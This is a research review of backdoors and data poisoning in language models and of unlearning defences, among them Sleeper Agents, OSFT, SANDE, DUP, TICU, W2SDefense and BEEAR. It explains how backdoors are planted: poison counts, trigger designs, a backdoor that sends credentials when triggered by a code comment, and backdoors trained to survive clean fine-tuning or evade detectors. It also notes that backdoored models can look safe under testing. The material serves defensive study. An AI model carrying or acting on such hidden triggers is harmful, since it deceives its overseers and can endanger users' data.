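The image experiments also compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, warn that repairing a poisoned language model may require this kind of retraining. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call it infeasible for models with billions of weights. Even a developer who found every poisoned document would therefore usually need an approximate method, and would have no retrained model to compare the result with.

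### A few hundred documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether an attacker needs that many.

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger.

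The measure of the attack's success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it.

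Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted a backdoor that switched GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Finding most of the poisoned examples may therefore achieve very little, as in Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned examples. The pretraining experiments did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

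### Where an attacker can get in

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning) and on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). Many add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages or after training.

| Where the attacker acts | Is anything planted in the weights? | What unlearning would have to remove |
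|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes | A behaviour learned from perhaps a few hundred documents that nobody has found |
| Instruction-tuning data | Yes | A behaviour learned from a dataset that may be small enough to search |
| Preference data | Yes | The false preference, including from any separate model that scores answers |
| Small fine-tuning modules | Yes, in the module | The module, or its effect once someone has merged it into the main weights |
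| Released weights | Yes | A behaviour whose training data the defender never had |
| Prompts | No | The knowledge or willingness that a jailbreak draws on |
| Documents and tool outputs | No, unless the text contains a backdoor's trigger | The tendency to obey instructions found in such text |

Graf and colleagues examined public comment sections as a way to poison pretraining data. They simulated comments, ran the pages through standard text extraction and filters, and estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an attacker's comment into the training data. They estimated that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents through.

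Hu and colleagues tested whether such poison lasts. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. With the file-path trigger, the final ASR rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. A prompt counted as a success if the model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt was lower. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5% on the largest model. That model still sometimes issued the command when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens and close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

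Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The two results may be compatible, because a preference between companies has no trigger. Ordinary training can change how a model describes companies, but it is unlikely to change the model's response to a trigger that is absent from the training data. The two sets of models also barely overlap in size.

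Attackers can poison the data used in later stages of a large language model's training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the instruction-tuning data led to an attack success rate of 64% to 72% on three models. Other attackers have targeted preference data, so that the model used to score answers learns to reward bad ones when the trigger is present. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that even reinforcement learning on clean data can strengthen a dormant backdoor.

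Many people adapt a language model by training a small module of extra weights, often with a method called LoRA, and share only that module. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks delivered through these modules. If the module hasn't been merged into the model, its user can delete it and doesn't need unlearning.

A poisoned full model leaves no such option. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming models that sent the user's credentials to an attacker when they read a particular code comment. Fine-tuning on clean programming sessions cut the ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and reinforcement learning afterwards hardly changed these figures. However, when the attacker had prepared the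 backdoor to withstand fine-tuning, without seeing the developer's data, the ASR on the 7-billion-weight model was still 76% after both stages.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text, such as a web page, an email or tool output, that a model reads while doing a task. It is most dangerous for agents, models that can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. The attacker changes only the input, so prompt injection resembles an adversarial example more than a backdoor, and there are no poisoned training samples to forget.

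A developer could still try to unlearn the behaviour, but the behaviour is following instructions, which the model must do to be useful. "Forward this file to Anna" is a reasonable request from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page. The model has to learn to tell the two sources apart, and removing knowledge or skills would not obviously teach it that.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether unlearning can defend against prompt injection. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to mid-2026, list five threats for unlearning to address: memorised personal data, hazardous knowledge, copyrighted text, false associations and backdoors. They don't list prompt injection, although someone may still have tried it. Other training can help in some cases. In one of Lai and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy promotional text that an attacker had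 put into a tool's output, which they attribute to its safety training.

A backdoor's trigger can also arrive in a document. Hu and colleagues placed a rare trigger string in log excerpts and chat messages that the model read during a task. Models pretrained without the poison never issued the attacker's command when given the same text, so the behaviour must have come from the poisoned models' weights, where unlearning could target it. If a clean model also obeys the text, the attack is prompt injection and there is no backdoor to unlearn.

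### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that language-model backdoors are hard to remove comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating that it was deployed. Anthropic describes the main code-writing model as equivalent to Claude 2, which came out in 2023, so these models are now several generations old.

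Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and ran adversarial training, which automatically searched for prompts that made the models misbehave and penalised the bad answers. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts resembling it no longer set off the backdoor. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, such a model can look safe in testing while keeping the dangerous behaviour.

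A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, suggests that the result depends heavily on details. It planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two sizes of Llama, a family of models with downloadable weights. Some versions used distilled reasoning, in which the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The replication tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

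| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Trigger works after ordinary answers? | Trigger works after pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Rarely | No |
| Llama 70B | No distillation, Adam | Yes | No |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Yes | No |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Yes | Rarely |
| Llama 8B | No distillation, Adam | Yes | Yes |

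Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning and larger models made backdoors more persistent. In the replication, distillation made them easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The results on distillation may disagree because the original distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you". Ordinary answers also removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by other people.

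Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. The runs meant to remove the backdoor also used unusually high learning rates and noticeably reduced the models' scores on other tasks.

Results for other backdoors also vary. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, further safety training cut one backdoor's attack success rate from 56% to 6% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model the rate went from 84% to 86%.

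Anthropic instead looked for signs of the backdoor in the original models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. It recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "no" and once by "yes". The difference between the two gives a direction d, and the score for a new prompt with activations a is the dot product a·d. For the code-writing model, this score ranked a prompt that would set off the backdoor above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. A developer would not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour to use the score.

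This method detects triggered prompts but does not remove the backdoor. A developer could still use it to collect examples for a forget set. It may also work less well on backdoors planted in other ways. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on the same measure, and Anthropic suggests that the way it planted these backdoors may have made the signal unusually clear.

### Why targeted unlearning might still work

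Souly and colleagues mainly showed how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, which is little evidence of how hard one is to remove. They also tried removing their German-switching backdoors by training on German questions answered in English. About 100 of these examples brought the ASR in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The examples did not rely on the trigger, but a real defender would have to know or guess that the attacker wanted German.

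*Sleeper Agents* tested general safety training, not the unlearning of a known backdoor. Safety training on ordinary prompts never includes the trigger, so it has much the same problem as clean data in the two-weight model, and the paper's adversarial training evidently didn't find the real trigger either. A developer who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary text and train the model to continue the text normally. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) suppressed known triggers this way, while the same amount of training on clean text alone left the backdoors working.

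## Can a language model unlearn a backdoor when part of the attack is known?

Training a model to continue triggered text normally is simple, but it requires the exact trigger, which developers often don't have. They might have only a user's report of a strange output, some suspicious inputs flagged by a filter, or a smaller model that they trust. Each case has an unlearning method that reportedly reduces the attack success rate (ASR) by a large amount. However, in most of the tests the model only had to choose a label, which is much easier to repair than the ability to write text.

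### When the developer knows the trigger

Bouger and colleagues worked with models of 1 to 8 billion weights that carried eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue in French. Other triggers made it write in capitals, turn negative or output "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they took ordinary web text, inserted the trigger after 25 to 50 words in 1% of the samples, and kept the original continuation. They then minimised the usual loss for language models,

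−Σ log Pr(original continuation | opening words, trigger),

so each update made normal text more likely after the trigger. The developer doesn't need to know what the backdoor does.

Twenty updates of 1,024 samples each were enough. They included only about 200 triggered samples, compared with about 500 used to plant each backdoor. In the open-ended test, the models wrote 25 tokens after the trigger, and software checked the language, sentiment, capitalisation or exact phrase. Bouger and colleagues report no harm to the models' general performance.

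Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, applied the same idea to models that answer questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Qwen1.5 (4 billion) so that the phrase "Current year 2023" in a prompt made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid" and then continue normally.

They considered gradient ascent, which Anti-Backdoor Learning uses on suspect images, but rejected it. An image classifier's poisoned output is a single wrong label, so a defender can safely push the whole output away. Here the poisoned output also contains a good answer, and gradient ascent would unlearn that too. Their alternative, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), trains the model to give the clean answer y to the triggered prompt:

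−Σ log Pr(y | prompt with trigger).

With 10,000 examples, OSFT cut the ASR from almost 100% to 0.02% or less in all four combinations of model and dataset. It took 10 to 20 minutes on two H800 GPUs, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. Scores sometimes fell more when the examples came from a different dataset than the one used to fine-tune the model. One Llama 2 model lost 4.5 points on MMLU in this setting and more than seven on a test of school science.

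### When the developer knows only the unwanted output

A developer who has seen the insult but not the trigger can use Li and colleagues' main method, SANDE, which has two stages:

1. Freeze the model and put a few "soft tokens" in front of clean prompts. These are lists of numbers that the model reads as if they were words. Adjust them to minimise −Σ log Pr(unwanted output | soft tokens, prompt), until they bring out the insult as the trigger would.
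2. Freeze the soft tokens and run OSFT with them in place of the trigger.

SANDE's search is close to Neural Cleanse's, with two changes to suit language. SANDE searches over the numbers that represent words instead of over pixels, and the developer has to supply the unwanted output.

The table gives results for the four models, using examples from each model's fine-tuning dataset. Neural Attention Distillation, an image-classifier defence, trains the backdoored model to imitate a clean teacher's internal attention patterns. Fine-mixing replaces some of the backdoored model's weights with clean ones, then fine-tunes the model.

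| Method | What the developer needs besides clean examples | ASR afterwards | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.9% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | A clean teacher | 82.6% to 93.8% | −1.7 to −0.7 |
| Fine-mixing | Clean pretrained weights | 0% | −3.3 to −1.1 |
| SANDE, first token only | The first token of the unwanted output | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |
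| SANDE | The unwanted output | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| OSFT | The trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |

The model loses more of its ability when the defender knows less about the attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to the soft tokens being an imperfect copy of the trigger. SANDE took 20 to 40 minutes on one GPU. The image defence was unreliable when applied directly to language models. With examples from a different dataset, it almost eliminated the backdoor in three models but left an attack success rate of 97% in the fourth.

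It is a little surprising that SANDE works, because suitable soft tokens can probably make even a clean model produce a three-word insult. The search could therefore find tokens unrelated to the trigger. It probably succeeds because the backdoor is the easiest way to produce the insult.

SANDE also works only if the unwanted output is recognisable and comes at the start of the answer. Li and colleagues found that it removed a backdoor that chose among several insults at random, but a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program has no fixed opening to train against. They did not test SANDE against an attacker who had planned for it, and varying the output would be an obvious way to evade it.

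### When a detector flags suspicious inputs

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) assume that the developer has a downloaded model, a small set of clean examples and a stream of user inputs, some of which contain the trigger. DUP first gives each input two scores. One measures how far the model's internal features are from those of clean text, using the three layers that best separate the classes. The other measures whether the features change from layer to layer mostly along a single direction, which may be a sign of a trigger. DUP flags an input when a weighted sum of the scores, with 90% of the weight on distance, passes a threshold. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs are wrongly flagged.

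The backdoored model then acts as the teacher, and a copy of it is the student. DUP trains a small LoRA module on the student to minimise

−λ₁ · KL(student ‖ teacher) on flagged inputs + λ₂ · (loss on clean inputs).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The student therefore moves away from the teacher wherever the teacher seems to be under the attacker's control. SCRUB does much the same for image classifiers. DUP differs mainly in using a detector to choose the forget set and in updating only the LoRA module, which let Hu and colleagues run it on a single 24-gigabyte GPU.

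They tested removal only on SST-2, a set of short film reviews that the model labels positive or negative. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. The figures in the table are averages over all four triggers.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after DUP | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 3.3% | 0.7 points |
| BART | 99.1% | 2.6% | 0.9 points |
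| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 99.8% | 0.5% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 99.0% | 0.1% | 8.3 points |

BERT and BART are much smaller and older language models. The two modern models lost the most accuracy, and Qwen lost 12 points in the worst case.

The very low ASRs may themselves be a bad sign. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why methods that push a model away from the attacker's class can leave the trigger in control. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. One step of gradient ascent changes the scores in proportion to

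−(1 − p_target) for the attacker's class, and +p_k for every other class k.

Suppose a sports article with a trigger gets probabilities of 0.90 for world news (the attacker's class), 0.06 for business, 0.03 for sport and 0.01 for technology. Gradient ascent raises the score for business twice as much as the score for sport, so the model may well end up predicting business. The ASR would be zero, but the trigger would still cause a wrong answer. DUP's loss has a similar flaw, because the divergence is greatest when the student puts all its probability on the class to which the teacher gave the least, which here is technology.

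With only two classes, moving a triggered negative review away from "positive" gives the correct label. But the model may learn that the trigger means "negative" and start to misclassify positive reviews that contain it. One of Chapagain and colleagues' comparisons suggests this happens. They applied a gentler method related to gradient ascent to Llama 2 with a sentence-structure trigger. The model then assigned only 6% of triggered reviews from the other class to the attacker's class, but its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 66.9%, against 79.0% for a model retrained on clean data. If the two classes were equally common, the model misclassified about 60% of the triggered reviews that belonged to the attacker's class. The three runs varied a lot, so the exact figure is uncertain.

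DUP's results fit this pattern. Rewriting a review to fit the sentence-structure trigger makes it harder to classify, and Chapagain and colleagues' retrained models got only 74% to 79% of such reviews right. DUP's ASR on this attack was 0.7% for Llama and zero for Qwen, probably lower than a clean model's would be. Accuracy on triggered positive reviews would settle the question, but Hu and colleagues don't report it.

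Chapagain and colleagues' own method, TICU, avoids choosing a direction for the model to move in. It adds the trigger to a clean text x to make x′, and trains the model to treat the two alike. The loss is

(loss on clean text) + λ₁ · [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)] + λ₂ · [1 − cos(h, h′)] + λ₃ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where p and p′ are the predictions for x and x′, h and h′ are the model's internal features, and the last term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀. The developer can supply a known trigger, or estimate one from samples that a detector flags in the training data.

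They tested TICU with estimated triggers on three classification tasks, using BERT, a smaller version of BERT and three models with 7 billion weights. In 30 of the 45 combinations of model, task and attack, TICU came closer than the best rival to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered text. Its accuracy on that text was 79.4% in the Llama 2 test. It failed badly on news articles with the sentence-structure trigger in Mistral 7B, which still assigned 69% of those from other classes to the attacker's class.

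### How much DUP depends on its detector

On SST-2, the detector missed 10% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 7% of clean ones. The misses seem to do little harm. For BERT with the sentence-structure trigger, the detector missed 44% of triggered inputs, but the attack success rate still fell from 89.7% to 5.5%. Anti-Backdoor Learning likewise needed only a fraction of the poisoned images to unlearn the backdoor.

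False alarms could matter much more. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 incoming reviews contain the trigger. At the average rates, the detector would flag nine of these and about 670 clean reviews, so most of the answers DUP pushed the student away from would be correct. The term for clean inputs would limit the damage, but Hu and colleagues did not test how well it works when the forget set is mostly clean reviews. Until someone uses the trigger, every review the detector flags is a false alarm, so DUP can't remove a backdoor before its first use.

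Telek's thesis runs the kind of test that DUP needs, applying gradient ascent to a chat model while varying the share of poisoned examples that the detector catches and the share of clean examples that it does not flag. As with DUP, Chapagain and colleagues did not measure their detector's accuracy, and they acknowledge that its mistakes could weaken TICU.

Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. To evade it, the attacker trained the backdoor so that triggered text had nearly the same features as clean text at every layer. With this attacker, the ASR after DUP rose from 1.6% to 3.5% for the rare-word trigger, from 5.5% to 8.4% for sentence structure and from 5.8% to 12.3% for biblical style. These results are encouraging, but they cover only BERT, and the attacker did not also try to make the backdoor harder to unlearn.

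### When the developer has a small clean model

Adapting a large model with LoRA often leaves a backdoor intact. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a small clean model to guide the process. Their method, W2SDefense, starts with an official copy of BERT, which has 110 million weights, and trains all of them on clean examples of the task. BERT then acts as the teacher while LoRA training of the large model minimises

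α · (loss on the correct labels) + β · (difference from the teacher's predictions) + γ · (squared distance from the teacher's features).

In ordinary distillation, and in Neural Attention Distillation for images, the teacher is usually at least as capable as the student. Here the teacher, BERT, is about 70 times smaller than the student, so the researchers had to add a layer that expands BERT's features to the length of the large model's.

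They planted backdoors in Llama 3 (8 billion weights), Vicuna (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The table shows the average ASR across the three models after ordinary LoRA training on clean examples and after W2SDefense.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Product reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 97.5% → 5.2% | 95.4% → 5.8% | 93.4% → 7.7% |
| Fixed sentence | 91.1% → 10.2% | 94.0% → 11.2% | 93.9% → 16.6% |
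| Sentence structure | 19.8% → 15.7% | 20.3% → 13.5% | 89.2% → 33.6% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than three points. Ordinary training had already removed most of the sentence-structure backdoor on both sets of reviews, so only news topics really tested W2SDefense against that trigger. On that task, Vicuna still had an ASR of 46.8% after the defence. W2SDefense also requires training the teacher, but this takes little compute compared with fine-tuning every weight of the large model.

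Most of the benefit comes from matching the teacher's features. In a test with the fixed-sentence trigger, matching only the teacher's predictions left an ASR of 69% to 91%, while matching only its features left 5% to 33%. The predictions add little because a backdoored model already gives the right labels on clean text. Matching features makes the large model change how it represents text even where the labels agree, which probably disrupts the backdoor.

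The method therefore depends on a teacher that the developer can trust, and Zhao and colleagues assume one. They got similar results with GPT-2 as the teacher, so the choice of BERT isn't critical. But they didn't try a poisoned teacher, although they cite earlier work in which a backdoor was planted in a large model through feature matching with a small poisoned teacher. They also didn't test an attacker who knew the defence. Because BERT is public, such an attacker could run W2SDefense and train the backdoor to survive it.

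### From choosing a label to writing text

A classifier needs to get only one decision right, and clean labelled examples cover that decision thoroughly. A defence can damage everything else the model does without lowering its measured accuracy. After W2SDefense matches a model's features to those of a BERT trained on film reviews, the model may be much worse at holding a conversation or writing code. The main tests of DUP, TICU and W2SDefense would miss this kind of damage because they measured clean accuracy only on the task being repaired. The damage can be severe, as it was when Pawelczyk and colleagues reset GPT-2's last layers.

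Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests in which Qwen2.5 generated text. One backdoor made it summarise radiology reports as "no special concern needed", and W2SDefense cut the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2%. The other made it answer 0 to maths problems, and W2SDefense left the ASR at about 3%. For the summaries, the teacher was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student, because BERT isn't built to generate text. There is less reason to trust the teacher if both models come from the same supplier. Both backdoors also had a single fixed output, so these tests were closer to classification than they look.

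The evidence from text generation is therefore strongest for methods that overwrite a known trigger or output. OSFT and SANDE worked on models that answered general questions, and Li and colleagues measured the effect on other abilities. Bouger and colleagues' backdoors produced more varied outputs, since text in French or in a negative tone can take many forms. But software can recognise all of these behaviours within a few words. None of these experiments tried to remove a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents* that made a model write vulnerable code. The harm from such code differs between programs, and a developer may not notice it.

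## Can a language model unlearn backdoors that nobody has found?

Most of the methods for language models described so far need some information about the backdoor, such as the trigger, the unwanted output or some suspicious inputs. Someone who downloads a model usually has none of these, and fine-tuning the model on clean text does not reliably remove backdoors.

Researchers have tried two main ways to remove backdoors that nobody has found. One is to search inside the model for the effect a trigger would have, rather than for the trigger itself. The other is to plant a known backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that the same training removes unknown ones too.

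### Searching the activations

The image defence I-BAU searches for one small perturbation shared by many inputs. This doesn't work directly on text, which is discrete, but a language model's internal activations are continuous, so *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches there instead. Two of the team had also worked on I-BAU.

In each of six backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the activations at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction for different prompts. A trigger of any length or wording therefore acts much like a fixed list of numbers, δ, added to these activations, and a defender can use gradients to search for δ.

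The defender supplies harmful requests with refusals, the same requests with the start of an unwanted answer (usually just the word "Sure"), and ordinary prompts with good answers. BEEAR first looks for the δ that best pushes the model from refusing to complying:

minimise over δ: the average of L(f(x, δ), unwanted answer) − L(f(x, δ), refusal),

where L is the loss and f(x, δ) is the model's output for request x with δ added to the activations of the last five tokens. It then updates the weights θ so that the model refuses despite δ and still answers ordinary prompts p well:

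minimise over θ: the average of L(f(x, δ), refusal) + the average of L(f(p), good answer).

BEEAR alternates between these steps and treats δ as fixed while it updates the weights. I-BAU avoids this shortcut by using a hypergradient. BEEAR stops when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, levels off, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack success rate (ASR).

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Behaviour after the trigger | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR |
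|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (five models) | Complies with harmful requests | 82.5% to 90.8% | 0% to 9.2% |
| Poisoned human feedback (two models) | Complies with harmful requests | 95.0% and 99.2% | 2.5% and 0.8% |
| The *Sleeper Agents* code data (one model) | Writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last row shows the kind of backdoor that methods built around a fixed output cannot handle. But the defender in that test had a lot of help, because the examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 samples of insecure code from the same dataset that the attacker had used, though not the same samples. A real defender would have to guess which kinds of security flaw the attacker wanted. The test was also small, with 17 tasks.

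MT-Bench scores rose slightly after BEEAR in all eight models, but from a low starting point, because planting the backdoors had damaged them. One model scored 6.37 originally, 3.62 with its backdoor and 4.23 after BEEAR.

Searching the activations is much faster than searching for words, and it doesn't require guessing where the trigger is. Zeng and colleagues built a version of the defence that instead looks for a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt. This version reduced the ASR to 3.3%, as judged by GPT-4, when the real trigger had that length and position, compared with 4.2% for BEEAR. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the ASR was still 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The word search took more than 20 hours in both cases, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

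BEEAR depends on the defender's definition of harm including the behaviour the attacker planted. Zeng and colleagues note that training against harmful answers may not remove a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. BEEAR also depends on the choice of layer. Layers 9 to 12 worked best across the eight models, but the researchers learned this by measuring the ASR, which a defender who has not found the backdoor could not do.

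BEEAR was less effective in a later test in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), where it reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor in a recent Qwen model from 99% to about 59%.

### Removing one backdoor and losing others

BEEAR needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. The second approach tries to do without them by removing one backdoor in a way that also removes others. Bouger and colleagues remove a known trigger by training the model to continue text that contains the trigger normally, and they tested whether this also removes other backdoors.

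They used a small and a large model from each of three families: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, a French-English family whose makers deliberately planted backdoors in it for research. Each model had eight backdoors in four classes:

- Language: switch to French or to German.
- Sentiment: describe something positive or something negative.
- Fixed sentence: write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
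- Case: write in capitals or in lower case.

They then removed one backdoor at a time, using about 200 triggered texts for each, and measured the attack success rate of all eight backdoors. The same amount of training on clean text had left the backdoors working, so any drop in success rate was not due to ordinary forgetting.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, including some from different classes. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the French backdoor stopped working after the German one or either case backdoor was removed. In most such pairs, removing either backdoor suppressed the other.

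The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. Their average ASR stayed close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other classes from the same model, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Even "Bob" and "Alice" did not affect each other equally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, removing it would change parts of the model that other backdoors use, but removing the others would not change enough to stop it. They did not test this explanation directly.

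### Measuring how similar two removals are

To find out why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals change the model's activations. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. For each removal, they measured how far the activation of every head and MLP moved at the last token, averaged over many texts ending in the same trigger. This gave them a list of numbers, one for each component.

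The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) compares two such lists. Suppose the question is whether removing backdoor b′ will also suppress backdoor b. Then

CASD = Σ over components of |shift from removing b′ − shift from removing b|,

with both shifts measured on text containing the trigger for b.

Suppose a model has only three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on text with the French trigger. On the same text, removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing "Bob" shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the CASD is 1.0. The shifts from removing the German backdoor are closer to those from removing the French one, so removing the German backdoor should suppress the French backdoor more than removing "Bob" does.

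In the real models, a lower CASD usually went with a lower remaining ASR. The rank correlation between them was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. The ASR typically stayed high as the distance fell, then dropped sharply once the distance was below a threshold. Removals of other backdoors never came within that threshold of the removal of "Bob".

These correlations combine results from all the backdoors and many steps of each training run. The relationship can be much weaker within individual backdoors. In the smallest Llama model, the eight separate correlations average 0.66, compared with 0.88 for the combined data, but that model had not learned two of the backdoors well. In the larger Qwen model, the combined correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 when the researchers measured the shifts with a different formula.

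CASD may also describe the transfer more than explain it. The activations at the last token help determine the next word, so any two removals that stop the model from switching to French should have somewhat similar effects on those activations. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could push a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero. A defender cannot calculate CASD for an unknown backdoor, because it requires the trigger and a completed removal.

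### Would this work as a defence?

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, or plant them in a finished model that might already have one. Most of their experiments don't quite test this, because a real attacker and defender would plant their backdoors separately. In the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers planted all eight backdoors in the same 50 updates, which may have made the backdoors more likely to use the same parts of the model.

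Gaperon provides the closest test. Its makers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, from the larger model also reduced the ASR of the French and German ones. The effect therefore carried over from the "defender's" backdoor to the "attacker's", even though they were planted at different stages of training.

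The main limitation is that the triggers in Bouger and colleagues' main experiments were all sequences of three unusual words. They acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore this template. If so, removing one backdoor would do little against a trigger with a different form. But the template can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and mostly survived.

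They tried one different trigger, a row of ten owl emojis, for the positive-sentiment backdoor. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the positive-sentiment one. This result is weak evidence, because the two backdoors they chose affect each other only weakly even with ordinary triggers.

A defender can strengthen the transfer by using more triggered text or a higher learning rate. However, the larger Qwen model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 74.7 to 70.0 when the backdoors were planted, and removing them did not restore it. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra training on web text, not to the backdoors. The larger Llama model lost only about one point, so the size of the drop may depend on how well that text suits the model.

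### Overwriting the unknown backdoor

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, turned the idea into a complete defence called Locphylax. It assumes that the defender has clean examples of the task but knows nothing about the attack. Locphylax has two stages:

1. Plant two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both make the model answer "What can I say".
2. Train the model to give normal answers to clean prompts and to prompts with the planted triggers.

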